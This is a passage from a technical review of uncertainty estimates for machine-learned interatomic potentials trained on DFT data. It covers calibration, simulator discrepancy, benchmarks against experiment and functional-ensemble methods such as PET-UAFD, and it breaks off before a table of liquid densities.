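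Ho and colleagues also report that their calibrated uncertainties carry over to other functionals. However, Kermode points out that they tested whether larger predicted uncertainties went with larger errors, not how often the intervals contained the right value. Error bars can rank predictions correctly by error and still all be too narrow. The other functionals are also simulators, so even intervals that reliably contained their results might not contain the experimental values.

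### How often the interval contains the truth

Suppose a model's fit errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 meV per atom, and its error bars are perfectly calibrated against DFT. Its 95% interval is the prediction plus or minus about 39 meV per atom (1.96 × 20), and it contains the DFT value 95% of the time.

Now suppose DFT puts every compound's formation energy 90 meV per atom too high, which is close to the average size of r2SCAN's errors. The interval then contains the true value only if the fit error cancels at least 90 − 39 = 51 meV of this offset. That requires a fit error more than 2.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true value for only about 0.6% of compounds.

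Improving the fit makes this worse. With a fit error of 10 meV, the interval shrinks to about ±20 meV and the chance that it contains the true value falls to about one in a trillion, even though the prediction is closer to the true value on average.

A constant offset would be easy to fix, because a few measurements would reveal it and the modeller could subtract it. In practice the offset varies with the chemistry. Suppose there are four equally large families of compounds, and the fit error is 20 meV per atom in all of them:

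| Family | DFT offset (meV per atom) | Interval contains DFT value | Interval contains true value | Contains true value after subtracting the average offset of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 95% | 95% | 6% |
| B | 40 | 95% | 48% | 68% |
| C | 90 | 95% | 0.6% | 83% |
| D | 150 | 95% | practically 0% | 2% |

The error bars are the same width in every family, so a user can't tell from them that the model is reliable for family A and useless for family D. Subtracting the average offset raises overall coverage only from 36% to 40% and makes the previously correct predictions for family A wrong.

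How wide an error bar must be also depends on the quantity being predicted, because offsets partly cancel in reactions between similar compounds. An error bar calibrated on DFT energies contains no information about which offsets will cancel.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

People often check a surprising prediction by running several potentials from different research groups. If the potentials were trained on data from the same functional, their agreement mostly confirms what that functional would give. In the hafnium oxide search, several public models agreed with one another, and with PBE, on the wrong ground state.

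Suppose half of a set of candidate compounds are really stable and DFT classifies 80% of them correctly, whether they are stable or not. Five models each reproduce DFT's verdict 90% of the time, and their mistakes in doing so are independent. If one model classifies a compound as stable, the probability that it really is stable is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If all five models predict that the compound is stable, DFT almost certainly does too, and the probability that it is stable rises to 80%. A hundred more models wouldn't raise it above 80%. Someone who treated the five predictions as independent, each with a 74% chance of being right, would calculate odds of (0.74/0.26)⁵, or about 187 to 1, and conclude that the compound was stable with a probability of 99.5%.

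Agreement among the models still makes a fit error unlikely, but a single DFT calculation would do the same. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the models were trained on data from different functionals, as in the ensembles Kellner and colleagues build, though functionals can share errors too.

### A bias that the jackknife missed

Kermode's study of silicon shows in detail how error bars can miss a shared error. It used two potentials fitted to the same database of DFT calculations, one with 223 adjustable coefficients and the other with 5,476. Kermode estimated their uncertainty with a jackknife that left out one atomic configuration at a time, using a formula that avoids refitting. The raw intervals were far too narrow, so Kermode widened them by a factor chosen to match the force errors on 248 held-out configurations.

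The resulting 95% intervals contained the DFT values for 17 of 20 properties with the small model and 15 with the larger one. The properties included stiffness, surface energies and defect energies. Scaled Bayesian intervals contained fewer, 15 and 12 respectively.

Both models got the same three defect energies wrong. These are the energies needed to insert an extra silicon atom into the crystal in three different arrangements. DFT gives 3.7 to 3.9 eV, and the larger model predicted values 0.37 to 0.60 eV too low.

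Kermode traced the misses to the training data. Every training configuration with a defect was a snapshot from a hot simulation, but the defect energies are for atoms that have settled into their resting positions. The model's error grew as the temperature fell. Because all the hot snapshots shared this bias, leaving out any one of them barely changed the fit, so the jackknife underestimated the uncertainty.

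Kermode then estimated the bias from the training labels. The first step was to subtract the model's energy from the DFT energy for each configuration with an extra atom, then subtract the corresponding error for a perfect crystal. Kermode plotted the results against the average squared force on the atoms, which indicates how hot the configuration was. Extending the line to zero force gave a bias of 0.38 eV for the larger model, which agrees fairly well with the errors of 0.37 to 0.60 eV.

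The correction, called a discrepancy term, leaves the prediction alone and widens its error bar:

new variance = old variance + (estimated bias)² + (standard error of that estimate)²

Adding the term raised the standard deviation for one of the three defects from 0.18 to 0.43 eV, where the actual error was 0.37 eV. With the term added to all the defect energies, the intervals contained all 20 DFT values for the small model and 18 of the 20 for the larger one. This is a weaker test than the original one because Kermode devised the term after seeing which properties the intervals had missed. The sample of 20 properties is also small.

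This study used DFT as the reference throughout. The bias came from the choice of training configurations, not from the functional, so it was part of the fit error, and the study illustrates only the logic of a shared error. Kermode could measure the bias because the DFT labels were correct by definition and the gap between label and model showed a trend. An error in the functional would be harder to find. PBE's own error is already in every PBE label, hot or cold, so the same plot would not show it, and finding it requires values from outside the simulator.

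### The Kennedy–O'Hagan model

Statisticians worked out how to include such outside values well before machine-learned potentials became common. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, considered how to adjust a simulator's unknown parameters to match measurements and then predict new ones. Their framework treats each measurement as a sum:

observation = simulator output + discrepancy + noise

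or, in symbols,

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for the conditions of the measurement, θ for the simulator's adjustable parameters and ε for random measurement error. The discrepancy δ(x) is reality minus the simulator's output at the best parameter values, which is the simulator error with the sign reversed. Kennedy and O'Hagan tried the method on data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia.

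A potential trained only on DFT labels has no observations z, so its training data contain no information about δ. Its error bar is calculated as if δ were zero.

Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan studied the consequences of that assumption in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014). They used an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator assumes that the work is βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without losses, and the true β is 0.65. But the real machine loses some work to friction, and it loses more as the effort increases:

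real work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The curve bends so slightly that it takes a lot of data to notice. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the estimates of β from fitting the straight line to measurements with x between 0.1 and 4, ignoring the discrepancy:

| Measurements | Estimated β | Standard deviation | Distance from the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 standard deviations |
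| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 standard deviations |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 standard deviations |

The estimate hardly moves, but its stated uncertainty shrinks by more than half. With unlimited data, the estimate would settle at 0.565 with no uncertainty. That value is wrong, and it also depends on where the measurements are taken. For x between 2 and 6, where friction matters more, the limit is 0.529. A Hubbard U fitted to oxidation energies probably fails on band gaps for a similar reason, because the fitted value compensates for errors specific to oxidation energies.

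### Why the discrepancy is hard to pin down

Including δ and estimating it along with β does not determine either one, because many combinations of the two fit the data equally well. At x = 4 the real machine does 2.17 units of work. If β is 0.65, the line gives 2.60 and the discrepancy is −0.43. If β is 0.50, the line gives 2.00 and the discrepancy is +0.17. Both pairs add up to 2.17. For any β, some δ makes the sum match the real curve at every x, so even unlimited measurements would determine only the sum.

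Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan tried a δ that could take almost any smooth shape and was zero on average. The range of plausible values for β became much wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value as data accumulated, but it still excluded the true value, 0.65. Predictions at x = 1.5, inside the range of the data, were good and improved with more measurements. At x = 6, well outside that range, more measurements didn't help because they contained no information about δ there.

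To do better, we need to know something about the discrepancy beforehand. For the machine, O'Hagan suggests requiring that δ be zero at zero effort and grow more negative as effort increases, since friction can only reduce the work. The equivalent for DFT would be knowing in which direction a functional errs for a class of compounds, and why. Chemists know some of this, for example that PBE overbinds O2, but they know much less about unfamiliar combinations of elements, where people most want predictions.

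Including a discrepancy doesn't guarantee calibrated error bars either, because their stated probability depends on what the modeller assumed about δ. In *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration*, Byun, Yoon and Chang (2026) applied the standard Kennedy–O'Hagan method to a measles outbreak in Malawi. In weeks with at least 300 cases, the nominal 90% band contained about 97% of the observations, so it was too wide for those weeks.

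### What conformal prediction would need

Conformal prediction does not avoid these difficulties when it is calibrated on simulated cases. It needs no assumption about the form of the discrepancy, but its guarantee requires the calibration cases to be exchangeable with the cases it is applied to, and simulated cases are not exchangeable with real ones.

Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, measured what happens when this condition fails. He trained a simple neural network on computer-generated images of a spacecraft to estimate which way it was facing, then used other generated images to calibrate regions that should contain the true orientation 90% of the time. The regions kept that coverage on new generated images. On photographs of a physical model of the spacecraft, they contained the true orientation only 21–38% of the time in soft light and 9–15%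 in harsh, sun-like light. The network's weakness can't explain the failure, because the conformal guarantee holds for weak models too. The generated and real images had similar distributions of distance to the spacecraft, so Dolgov attributes the extra difficulty of the real images to differences in appearance, such as reflections and hard shadows that the image generator gets wrong.

One partial remedy is to make the calibration cases more realistic. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) uses unlabelled photographs to translate generated images into the style of real ones, then calibrates on the translated images. This restored high coverage in its tests, but the regions were wider than necessary. The method has no formal guarantee, because the remaining loss of coverage depends on how much the errors on translated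 and real images differ, which can't be measured without real images with known answers. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) derives lower limits on coverage without such answers, but it has to assume a bound on the shift.

For a potential, the direct solution is to calculate the scores from measured values instead of DFT labels. The intervals then cover fit error, simulator error and measurement noise. In family C of the example, where the offset is 90 meV per atom, a 95% interval calibrated on many measured compounds would be about ±123 meV per atom and would contain the measured value about 95% of the time.

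The measured compounds also have to resemble the ones people will use the model for. The interval from family C would contain the true value for only 9% of compounds in family D. Calibrating on all four families together gives an interval of about ±167, which covers 95% of compounds overall but only 80% of those in D. Ho and colleagues describe a version that calibrates each class separately and gives each its own guarantee, but a 95% interval requires at least 19 cases in every class. The 44 solids in the reference data of Kellner and colleagues would be enough for two families.

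In searches for new materials, the existing measurements are of compounds that chemists managed to make, while most of the candidates have never been made. A search also favours compounds whose prediction errors make them look better than they are, so its finalists would have larger errors than the calibration set even if the two groups were chemically similar. A laboratory could address both problems by measuring a random sample of the finalists and calibrating on the results, provided that it can make every compound in the sample.

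## What happens when simulator-trained models are tested against experiment?

*UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani et al., 2025) compared machine-learned potentials with measurements of about 1,500 minerals with experimentally determined structures. The models did considerably worse than their scores against DFT would suggest. It is harder to establish how much of the error they inherited from DFT and how much they added.

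### Simulating 1,500 minerals

The largest of the benchmark's four sets has 1,343 ordered crystals, mostly at ordinary temperatures and pressures. The second has 75 minerals at unusual temperatures and pressures, the third has 50 disordered minerals, and the last has 100 crystals with measured elastic constants. Some of the minerals contain as many as 23 elements, while no structure in the MPtrj training set has more than nine.

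For the first three sets, the team built a block of roughly 100 to 200 atoms from each measured structure. A model then moved the atoms for 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) at the temperature and pressure of the measurement, while the block was free to swell or shrink. A run failed if it crashed, or if the density or the cell dimensions ended up more than 100% off. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded, along with the average errors in two elastic constants, which the team calculated separately:

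| Model | Successful runs | Error in C11 | Error in C44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orb-v2 | 100% | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| MatterSim | 100% | 16.0% | 29.9% |
| SevenNet | 97% | 22.5% | 40.0% |
| MACE-MP-0 | 84% | 22.7% | 32.5% |
| M3GNet | 7% | no usable results | no usable results |
| CHGNet | 6% | no usable results | no usable results |

Runs could crash even when their early errors in energy and force were small. Mannan and colleagues trace many of the crashes to how the models treat atoms that come very close together. At these short distances, the force curves of CHGNet and M3GNet were 100 to 1,000 times rougher than a standard smooth curve for two bonded atoms.

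The team calculated accuracy from the successful runs only. This makes models that fail often look more accurate than they are, because a model probably describes the minerals it crashes on badly. MACE-MP-0's average density error, for instance, leaves out about a sixth of the minerals. Raising the 100% cutoff to 150, 250 or 500% barely changed the results, but crashed runs have no final density, so they are left out at any cutoff. The cutoff is also lenient, since a run could count as a success even if the crystal lost half its density.

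Fifty picoseconds is short, but probably long enough for this purpose. Ten randomly chosen minerals settled within 10 to 15 picoseconds, and a solid's density changes little after that unless its structure changes. The runs would miss slower changes, such as a transformation into another crystal form. Longer runs would have needed much more processor time, and the benchmark already took 36,500 days of it.

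### Densities and elastic constants

Mannan and colleagues put the acceptable error in density at 2–3%, and none of the models met it. The four more stable models were off by up to about 10% on average. UMA and MACE-OMAT, two models trained on far more data, completed every run, but their densities were off by 5.34% and 6.89%. These two figures come from the 75 minerals at unusual temperatures and pressures, so they may not apply to ordinary conditions.

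Errors were typically two to three times larger for the disordered minerals, but some of the difference may come from how the team built the structures rather than from the models. X-ray measurements give the probability of finding each element at a position, and the team filled the positions at random according to those probabilities. Real crystals are often less random. In many silicates, for example, aluminium atoms tend not to occupy neighbouring positions. A random arrangement can therefore have a different density from the real mineral, so even a perfect potential could give the wrong density. Repeating the runs with several arrangements would show how much the choice of arrangement affects the results.

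Elastic constants measure how strongly a crystal resists small deformations, with C11 describing stretching along one axis and C44 describing shearing. They are second derivatives of the energy, but training fits only the energy and its first derivatives, so a model can fit its training data well and still get the stiffness wrong. Orb-v2 also predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, so its forces need not be consistent with any energy. Mannan and colleagues think this is why it predicted stiffness so badly even though it completed every run.

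More training data did not solve the problem. UMA's shear moduli (an overall measure of resistance to shearing) were off by 77% on average. For lead, it predicted −46 GPa, but the measured value is +10 GPa. A negative value means the crystal would give way under the slightest shear.

Some of the elastic errors probably come from the test procedure. For calcite, a crystal of calcium and carbonate groups, five models put the bulk modulus (the resistance to uniform compression) between 150 and 191 GPa, while the measured value is 69 GPa and DFT gives 78 GPa. It would be odd for such different models to make nearly the same mistake independently. The team deformed each crystal by at most 0.01% and then let the atoms relax until every force was below 0.05 eV/Å. A deformation that small changes the length of a carbon–oxygen bond by about 0.0001 Å, which produces a force of only about 0.006 eV/Å,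 well below the cutoff. The atoms may therefore never have relaxed. The calculation would then have squeezed the stiff carbonate groups along with everything else, whereas in a real crystal the softer gaps between them take up most of the compression.

Calcite also has the largest effect on the comparison with DFT. Mannan and colleagues conclude from ten materials that the models predict stiffness less accurately than DFT does. Without calcite, however, the average error in the shear modulus is 10% for MACE-MP-0, 14% for MatterSim and 16% for DFT. The other models do worse, and nine materials are too few to rank the methods, but these figures don't support a general conclusion that the models are less accurate than DFT on stiffness.

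The team also found little correlation between the models' scores for formation energies on Matbench Discovery and their scores against measured densities, cell dimensions and stiffness. With so few models, a single outlier such as Orb-v2 can hide a real relationship. Even so, a Matbench Discovery score is not a safe substitute for a test against experiment.

### How much of the error is inherited?

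In a comparison with experiment, the measurement's own error joins the fit error and the simulator error:

model − measurement = (model − simulator) + (simulator − truth) + (truth − measurement)

Comparing a model's predictions with experiment measures the total error but doesn't show how much comes from the simulator and how much from the model's fit to it. A density that is 5% too low could mean that the model exactly reproduced a 5% error in DFT. It could also mean that DFT was right and the model fit it poorly, or that DFT was 5% too high and the model predicted about 10% below it. Better labels would help in the first case, and a better fit in the second.

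Running the simulator on the same case separates the first part from the other two. Mannan and colleagues approximated this for ten minerals by looking up their DFT densities in the Materials Project. The models' average error was 5.2% and DFT's was 2.5%. The table splits MACE-MP-0's error for four of the minerals (densities in g/cm³):

| Mineral | Measured | DFT | MACE-MP-0 | DFT minus measured | MACE-MP-0 minus DFT |
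|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinnabar | 8.17 | 7.38 | 7.07 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Kaolinite | 2.57 | 2.50 | 2.31 | −0.07 | −0.19 |
| Quartz | 2.65 | 2.63 | 2.46 | −0.02 | −0.17 |
| Pyrite | 5.12 | 4.94 | 5.04 | −0.18 | +0.10 |

By these figures, the model inherited most of its error for cinnabar from DFT, but most of its error for quartz and kaolinite came from the fit. For pyrite, the fit error cancelled part of DFT's error. Taken at face value, the figures imply that much of the gap between these models and experiment was fit error.

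Ten minerals are a small sample, and cinnabar alone accounts for over a third of the models' total error. Without it, the average error falls to 3.7% for the models and 1.7% for DFT, so the models' error is still about twice as large. The models simulated the minerals at 298 K, while the DFT values are for absolute zero. Warming to room temperature typically expands a hard mineral by about 1% or less, which explains some of the difference but not the 6% for quartz.

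A more serious doubt is whether the DFT values came from PBE, as the paper says. PBE overestimates volume by an average of 0.77 Å³ per atom, which would make the volume of quartz about 6% too large and give a density near 2.50 g/cm³. The listed value of 2.63 would be expected from a more accurate functional, and the Materials Project also publishes r2SCAN calculations. If the quartz value came from r2SCAN, MACE-MP-0 would be only about 0.04 g/cm³ away from PBE, the functional it was trained on, and most of its error would be inherited after all. Settling this would require running PBE on these minerals with the settings of the training data and at the same temperature.

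### Running the simulator on the same cases

In *Dyna-Mat*, Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind, but without measurements. They simulated 17 materials directly with PBE, adding a dispersion term for molecular crystals, for up to about 21 picoseconds at temperatures from 293 to 1,500 K. They then repeated the simulations with 15 potentials, using the same starting structures and temperatures. Both sides of the comparison use the same functional, so its error cancels out.

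The models reproduced the arrangement of the atoms fairly well. The radial distribution function describes how many atoms lie at each distance from a given atom. The median error in this function was below 10% in every generation of models, on a scale where a structureless gas would score 100%. For the spectrum of atomic vibrations, the median error fell from about 25% in the oldest generation to 17% in the newest. Some of the remaining error is statistical noise, because the runs were short.

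Pressure was a different matter. The team fixed the size of each block, so an error in pressure shows how strongly a model would swell or shrink the crystal if it were free to do so. The median error was 0.82 GPa for the oldest models, and later generations did no better. A pressure error ΔP changes the volume by roughly

ΔV / V ≈ ΔP / K

where K is the bulk modulus. For a fairly soft mineral with a K of 40 GPa, 0.82 GPa corresponds to about 2% in volume, which nearly uses up the tolerance of 2–3% before the functional contributes any error.

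The newest generation had a median pressure error of 3.40 GPa, mainly because the UMA models made very large errors on the alloy Pt3Co. The crystal's measured dimensions were far from the equilibrium size that UMA predicts, and the smaller UMA model gave reasonable pressures after the team first used it to relax the crystal. MACE-MH-1-OMAT, from the same generation, had the lowest pressure error of all 15 models.

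Gawkowski and colleagues suspect that the stress labels are at fault. The large datasets use DFT settings that are adequate for energies and forces but may be too coarse for stresses. This might also explain why the mineral density results were so weakly related to leaderboard scores. In the *Dyna-Mat* tests, a model's Matbench Discovery score predicted its errors in structure and vibrations well, but no other score predicted its errors in pressure.

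A shorter time step might have prevented some of the crashes in the mineral benchmark. Mannan and colleagues used steps of 1 femtosecond there, while Gawkowski and colleagues obtained 20-picosecond runs from CHGNet with steps of 0.25 femtoseconds and a fixed block.

With only 17 materials and one DFT run for each, the averages depend heavily on individual cases such as Pt3Co. The reference calculations also used stricter settings than those used for most training data, so some of the apparent fit error is numerical error in the training labels.

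### Water: an error that is almost all inherited

Researchers have both simulated the density of liquid water directly with DFT and measured it precisely. In *How reproducible are first-principles simulations of liquid water?*, O'Neill, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied revPBE-D3, a popular relative of PBE with an added dispersion term. They calculated training labels with six DFT programs, using very strict settings, and trained a potential on each set. The potentials reproduced the density from direct DFT simulations to within 0.01 g/cm³, and their six densities agreed at 0.930 ± 0.017 g/cm³.

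Hydrogen nuclei are so light that their quantum motion affects the liquid. When the simulation included this motion, the potential predicted a density of 0.927 g/cm³, against a measured 0.997. Fitting error can explain only about 0.01 of that 0.07 shortfall, so most of it must come from the functional. The same potential did much better on the diffusion coefficient, which measures how fast molecules move through the liquid. It predicted 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ cm²/s, 6% above the measured 2.41 × 10⁻⁵.

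With the settings most researchers use, the densities ranged from 0.926 to 0.970 g/cm³ depending on the program. The highest value was closest to experiment, but only because a numerical error partly cancelled the functional's error. A modeller who judged the calculations by experiment alone would have preferred the less accurate version of revPBE-D3. Earlier studies of the same functional reported densities from 0.860 to 0.991 g/cm³, so some found excellent agreement with experiment and others poor.

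Other functionals err in the opposite direction. *MACE-POLAR-1* (2026) compares four potentials with the measured density of water over a range of temperatures. All four overestimate the density despite large differences in design, and the paper attributes this to the long-range correlation term in the functional used to compute their training labels. The evidence for this explanation is less direct than for revPBE-D3. It consists of the models' shared error, their good results for small clusters of water molecules, and reports that similar functionals also make water too dense.

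### Liquid metals, where the measurements disagree

X-rays give the dimensions of a crystal very precisely, so measurement error hardly matters for mineral densities. Molten metals are much harder to measure because they are extremely hot, they react with their containers, and currents in the liquid disturb measurements of diffusion. The results vary more than measured formation energies do for many compounds, and some metals have no diffusion data.

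Tai, Ogbebor and Freitas (2026), in *Stable Machine Learning Potentials for Liquid Metals via Dataset Engineering*, trained potentials for aluminium, cobalt, copper, magnesium, molybdenum, nickel, titanium and tungsten. When they trained a copper potential on snapshots from DFT simulations, simulations using it crashed at high temperatures, because atoms in a hot liquid occasionally come closer together than in any snapshot. The team then trained on ordinary crystals whose atoms they had displaced at random, which included more of these close encounters, and the resulting potentials were stable. About 50 such structures per metal were enough.

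For each metal, one potential was trained on PBE labels and another on r2SCAN labels, so the differences between their predictions come mainly from the functional. The r2SCAN potentials predicted denser liquids in which atoms diffuse more slowly. Neither functional was consistently closer to the measured densities and diffusion rates, partly because measurements for a single metal often differed from each other by as much as the predictions did.

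For copper, which potential looked more accurate depended on the experiment. The PBE potential agreed with diffusion rates measured by letting atoms spread along a long, thin tube, while the r2SCAN potential agreed with rates from neutron scattering. Tai and colleagues give more weight to the neutron data, which favour r2SCAN, because neutron scattering follows the motion of the atoms directly and avoids the effects of currents and container walls. They found diffusion measurements for only four of the eight metals.

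Melting points are much easier to measure, and the results are clearer. The PBE potentials predicted melting points between 117 K too low and 35 K too high, an error of at most about 6%. The r2SCAN potentials consistently predicted higher values. Menon and colleagues found a much larger error for gold, so PBE is not this accurate for every metal.

Tai and colleagues also found a way to anticipate the inherited error. They calculated the density of each solid metal directly with DFT, without a network, and compared it with experiment. Functionals that made the solid's density too high or too low tended to err in the same direction for the liquid. This suggests that much of the error in the liquids came from the functional, so a modeller can check a functional on the solid, where both calculation and measurement are easy, before relying on it for the liquid. The correlation depends somewhat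 on the team's choice of experiments, because they used one study of each liquid.

### Comparing models with one another

Long DFT simulations often require too much computation to serve as a reference. In the TEA Challenge 2023, developers of five kinds of model trained them on the same data, and the organisers ran all of them under identical conditions (Poltavsky, Puleva and colleagues, 2025, *Crash testing machine learning force fields for molecules, materials, and interfaces*). Comparing the models with one another can expose fit errors, but not errors that all the models learned from their labels.

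For two small protein fragments, the neural networks MACE and SO3krates predicted very similar motions when the training data covered all the relevant shapes. Their predictions diverged when the organisers left out some of those shapes. Poltavsky and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data now matters more than the choice between good architectures.

A flat molecule lying on a sheet of graphene was harder to model. MACE underestimated the binding energy, which the team could calculate with DFT, by about a quarter, and SO3krates underestimated it by about a third. Their force errors had not revealed this problem. Both networks ignore atoms beyond 5 or 6 Å, so they miss the weak attraction that remains at larger distances. The training data covered only separations of 3 to 5 Å, where the models got the slope of the energy nearly right. Developers have since added long-range forces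 to some models, including a later version of SO3krates.

The last system, a perovskite used in solar cells, has a measured infrared spectrum. Three of the models agreed with one another and with most of the measured peaks, but all three missed those at 360 and 1,140 cm⁻¹. Poltavsky and colleagues blame the DFT reference because an earlier DFT calculation had missed the same two peaks. That explanation is plausible but not certain, since the earlier calculation used a different functional and a simplified treatment of vibrations. Running the right functional on a crystal of this size would have taken too much computation.

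Measured vibrations could provide a much broader test. Han and Cheng (2025), in *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Real-Time Analysis*, tested several potentials on the calculated vibrations of nearly 5,000 crystals and used the potentials to interpret neutron-scattering measurements. The common benchmark for thermal conductivity covers 103 compounds of two elements each. Its reference values come from DFT rather than experiment, according to *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026).

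### Testing for basic physics

Researchers can detect some faults without DFT or experimental reference data. *MLIP Arena* (2025) describes a public platform that tests whether potentials obey rules that hold regardless of which functional produced the labels. For example, atoms pushed very close together should repel each other strongly, rotating a crystal should rotate the forces with it, and the total energy of an isolated system should stay constant.

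One test compresses and stretches 1,000 crystals. As a crystal expands from its compressed state, its energy should fall to a single minimum and then rise, so the slope of the energy curve should change sign exactly once. MACE-MPA averaged 1.04 sign changes and Orb-v2 averaged 1.32, so Orb-v2's curves had false bumps more often. Models that predict forces directly, as Orb-v2 does, also conserved energy less well when atoms moved into arrangements unlike the training data. Another test heats and compresses random mixtures of atoms to 3,000 K and 500 GPa, and many of the older models failed at such pressures.

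These tests catch serious faults, and they remain valid when a better functional appears. But PBE obeys the same rules, so a model that copied PBE perfectly, including its errors, would pass them all. *MLIP Arena* acknowledges that moving away from DFT references makes it harder to compare models directly.

The platform also compares the models' predictions with experimental measurements of how strongly carbon dioxide sticks to metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that could help capture it from the air. Many of the models' predictions were so far from the measured values that the models may be of little use for choosing between frameworks. The team suspects that the models describe the weak forces between the gas and the framework poorly. PBE without a dispersion term also describes such forces poorly, so DFT calculations on the same frameworks would be needed to tell how much of the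 error is inherited.

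## Can disagreement between simulators reveal where a model is wrong?

Most proposed materials have no measurements to test a model against, but a modeller can still calculate the same property with a second functional. If the two functionals give different values, at least one of them is wrong. If PBE and r2SCAN formation energies for a compound differ by 100 meV per atom, for example, the worse of the two must be off by at least 50 meV per atom. The gap doesn't limit how large the error can be, because both values may be far from the true one.

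Comparing DFT functionals used to be practical only for quantities that take a few DFT calculations, such as the stability of the GNoME crystals. Now a modeller can train a machine-learned potential on data from each functional and run the same long simulation with each potential, for example to find the density of a liquid.

### From Bayesian error estimation to BEEF

DFT users have long tried a second or third functional to see whether an answer changes. Mortensen, Kaasbjerg and colleagues, in *Bayesian Error Estimation in Density Functional Theory* (2005), turned this habit into a method. They wrote the exchange part of a PBE-type functional with three adjustable parameters and compared its results with the measured binding energies of 20 molecules and 11 solids. Instead of keeping only the best fit, they kept an ensemble of functionals, each with a probability proportional to

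exp(−C/T)

where C is half the sum of the functional's squared errors. T controls how far the ensemble spreads, and they set it in proportion to the smallest C that any choice of parameters could reach. If even the best functional fits the measurements badly, the ensemble is therefore broad. The spread of its predictions for a new quantity serves as the error bar.

The resulting error bar was 0.5 eV for the energy that binds copper atoms into a crystal, but only 0.004 eV for the energy difference between two crystal structures of copper, because errors in the two structures largely cancel. The smaller error bar fits with experience, since functionals of this type predict the right structure for almost every metal.

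Bayesian error estimation functionals (BEEF) put the method into everyday use. The best known, BEEF-vdW, adds a dispersion term. Its developers fitted it to data on molecules, reaction barriers, weak interactions, solids and the binding of molecules to surfaces, according to *Quantifying Confidence in DFT Predicted Surface Pourbaix Diagrams* (2017). A user runs one ordinary calculation and then evaluates many other functionals on the resulting electron density, which takes little extra time. *Quantification of uncertainty in first-principles predicted mechanical properties of solids* (2016) used an ensemble of 2,000 functionals.

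The developers of this ensemble tuned its spread to match BEEF-vdW's known errors on the fitting data. *Uncertainty quantification in first-principles predictions of phonon properties and lattice thermal conductivity* (2020) points out that the spread is not guaranteed to be suitable for other properties.

*Uncertainty-aware electronic density-functional distributions* (Hansen, Mortensen and colleagues, 2025) explains why such tuning was necessary. An ordinary Bayesian analysis assumes that one of the functionals it considers is right, so its error bars shrink as measurements accumulate even if every functional is wrong, as in O'Hagan's friction example. Hansen and colleagues instead fitted the width of the distribution directly, so that the error bars would match the actual errors.

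They tested this with direct DFT calculations on 222 molecules. The error bars were about the right size, and most of PBE's error was overbinding. Replacing PBE with the distribution's average functional removed this bias and cut the root-mean-square error from 0.179 to 0.090 eV per atom.

### How PET-UAFD works

In April 2026, Kellner and colleagues applied the same approach to machine-learned potentials. They called the result PET-UAFD, after its network type (PET) and the uncertainty-aware functional distribution (UAFD) of Hansen and colleagues.

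They began with five potentials trained on five variants of DFT: PBE, PBE with a Hubbard U, PBEsol, r2SCAN, and r2SCAN with a dispersion term called D3. They then combined the five energies into one:

E = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + w₃E₃ + w₄E₄ + w₅E₅

The weights must add up to one, so that adding the same constant to all five energies adds that constant to the combined energy. Individual weights can be negative, so a combination can fall somewhat outside the range of the five potentials.

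Next they fitted a bell-shaped distribution over the weights to four kinds of measurement. One was the atomization energy, the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into atoms, for 222 molecules. The others were the cohesive energy (the equivalent for a solid), the crystal dimensions and the bulk modulus of 44 solids. These were the numbers before the team removed outliers. For each measured value, the distribution gives an average prediction and a standard deviation σ, and the fit minimises the sum of

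(measured value − average prediction)² / σ² + log σ²

The fraction grows when the error bars are too short for the actual errors, and the logarithm grows when they are too long. If every data point had the same σ, the minimum would be where σ equals the root-mean-square error. At the centre of the fitted distribution, r2SCAN-D3 has a weight of 1.01 and the other four have weights between −0.08 and 0.12, so the best combination is nearly r2SCAN-D3 alone.

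For a property that needs a long simulation, sampling thousands of combinations would take too much computation. Because the weights add up to one, they can vary in only four independent directions. The team therefore used five members: the central combination, plus one moved by one standard deviation in each direction. If z₀ is the central member's prediction and z₁ to z₄ are the others', the variance is

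σ² = (z₁ − z₀)² + (z₂ − z₀)² + (z₃ − z₀)² + (z₄ − z₀)²

For water at room temperature, the central member predicts a density of 1.168 g/cm³ and the others predict 1.248, 1.282, 1.175 and 1.083. The others differ from the central prediction by 0.080, 0.114, 0.007 and −0.085. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0267, and σ is the square root of that sum, 0.163. The measured density is 0.997, which is 0.171 below the central prediction, or about one standard deviation.

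This still requires five simulations, and each step of each simulation requires all five potentials, so the computation is 25 times that of a single potential. A second version, PET-EXP, removes nearly all of the extra work. Its five potentials share most of one network and differ only in the final layers, which makes evaluating all five only slightly slower than evaluating one. The team then runs a single simulation with the central member and estimates what each of the others would have given:

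z_k ≈ z₀ − cov(z, E_k − E₀) / kT

Here E_k is the energy that member k gives to a snapshot, and cov is the covariance over the simulation's snapshots. If member k gives the denser snapshots a higher energy than the central member does, a simulation with member k would visit them less often, so the formula lowers the average density.

For the structure of liquid gallium, the error bars from this shortcut were almost the same as those from separate simulations. But the formula is an approximation that assumes small energy differences, so it is likely to be least accurate where the functionals disagree most. Gallium doesn't test that, because the functionals give fairly similar densities for it.

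### The test on 21 liquids

Kellner and colleagues tested PET-UAFD on 21 liquids, mostly molten metals and semiconductors. This was a demanding test because they had calibrated the distribution only on molecules and solids. The table gives the densities of five of the liquids in g/cm³:

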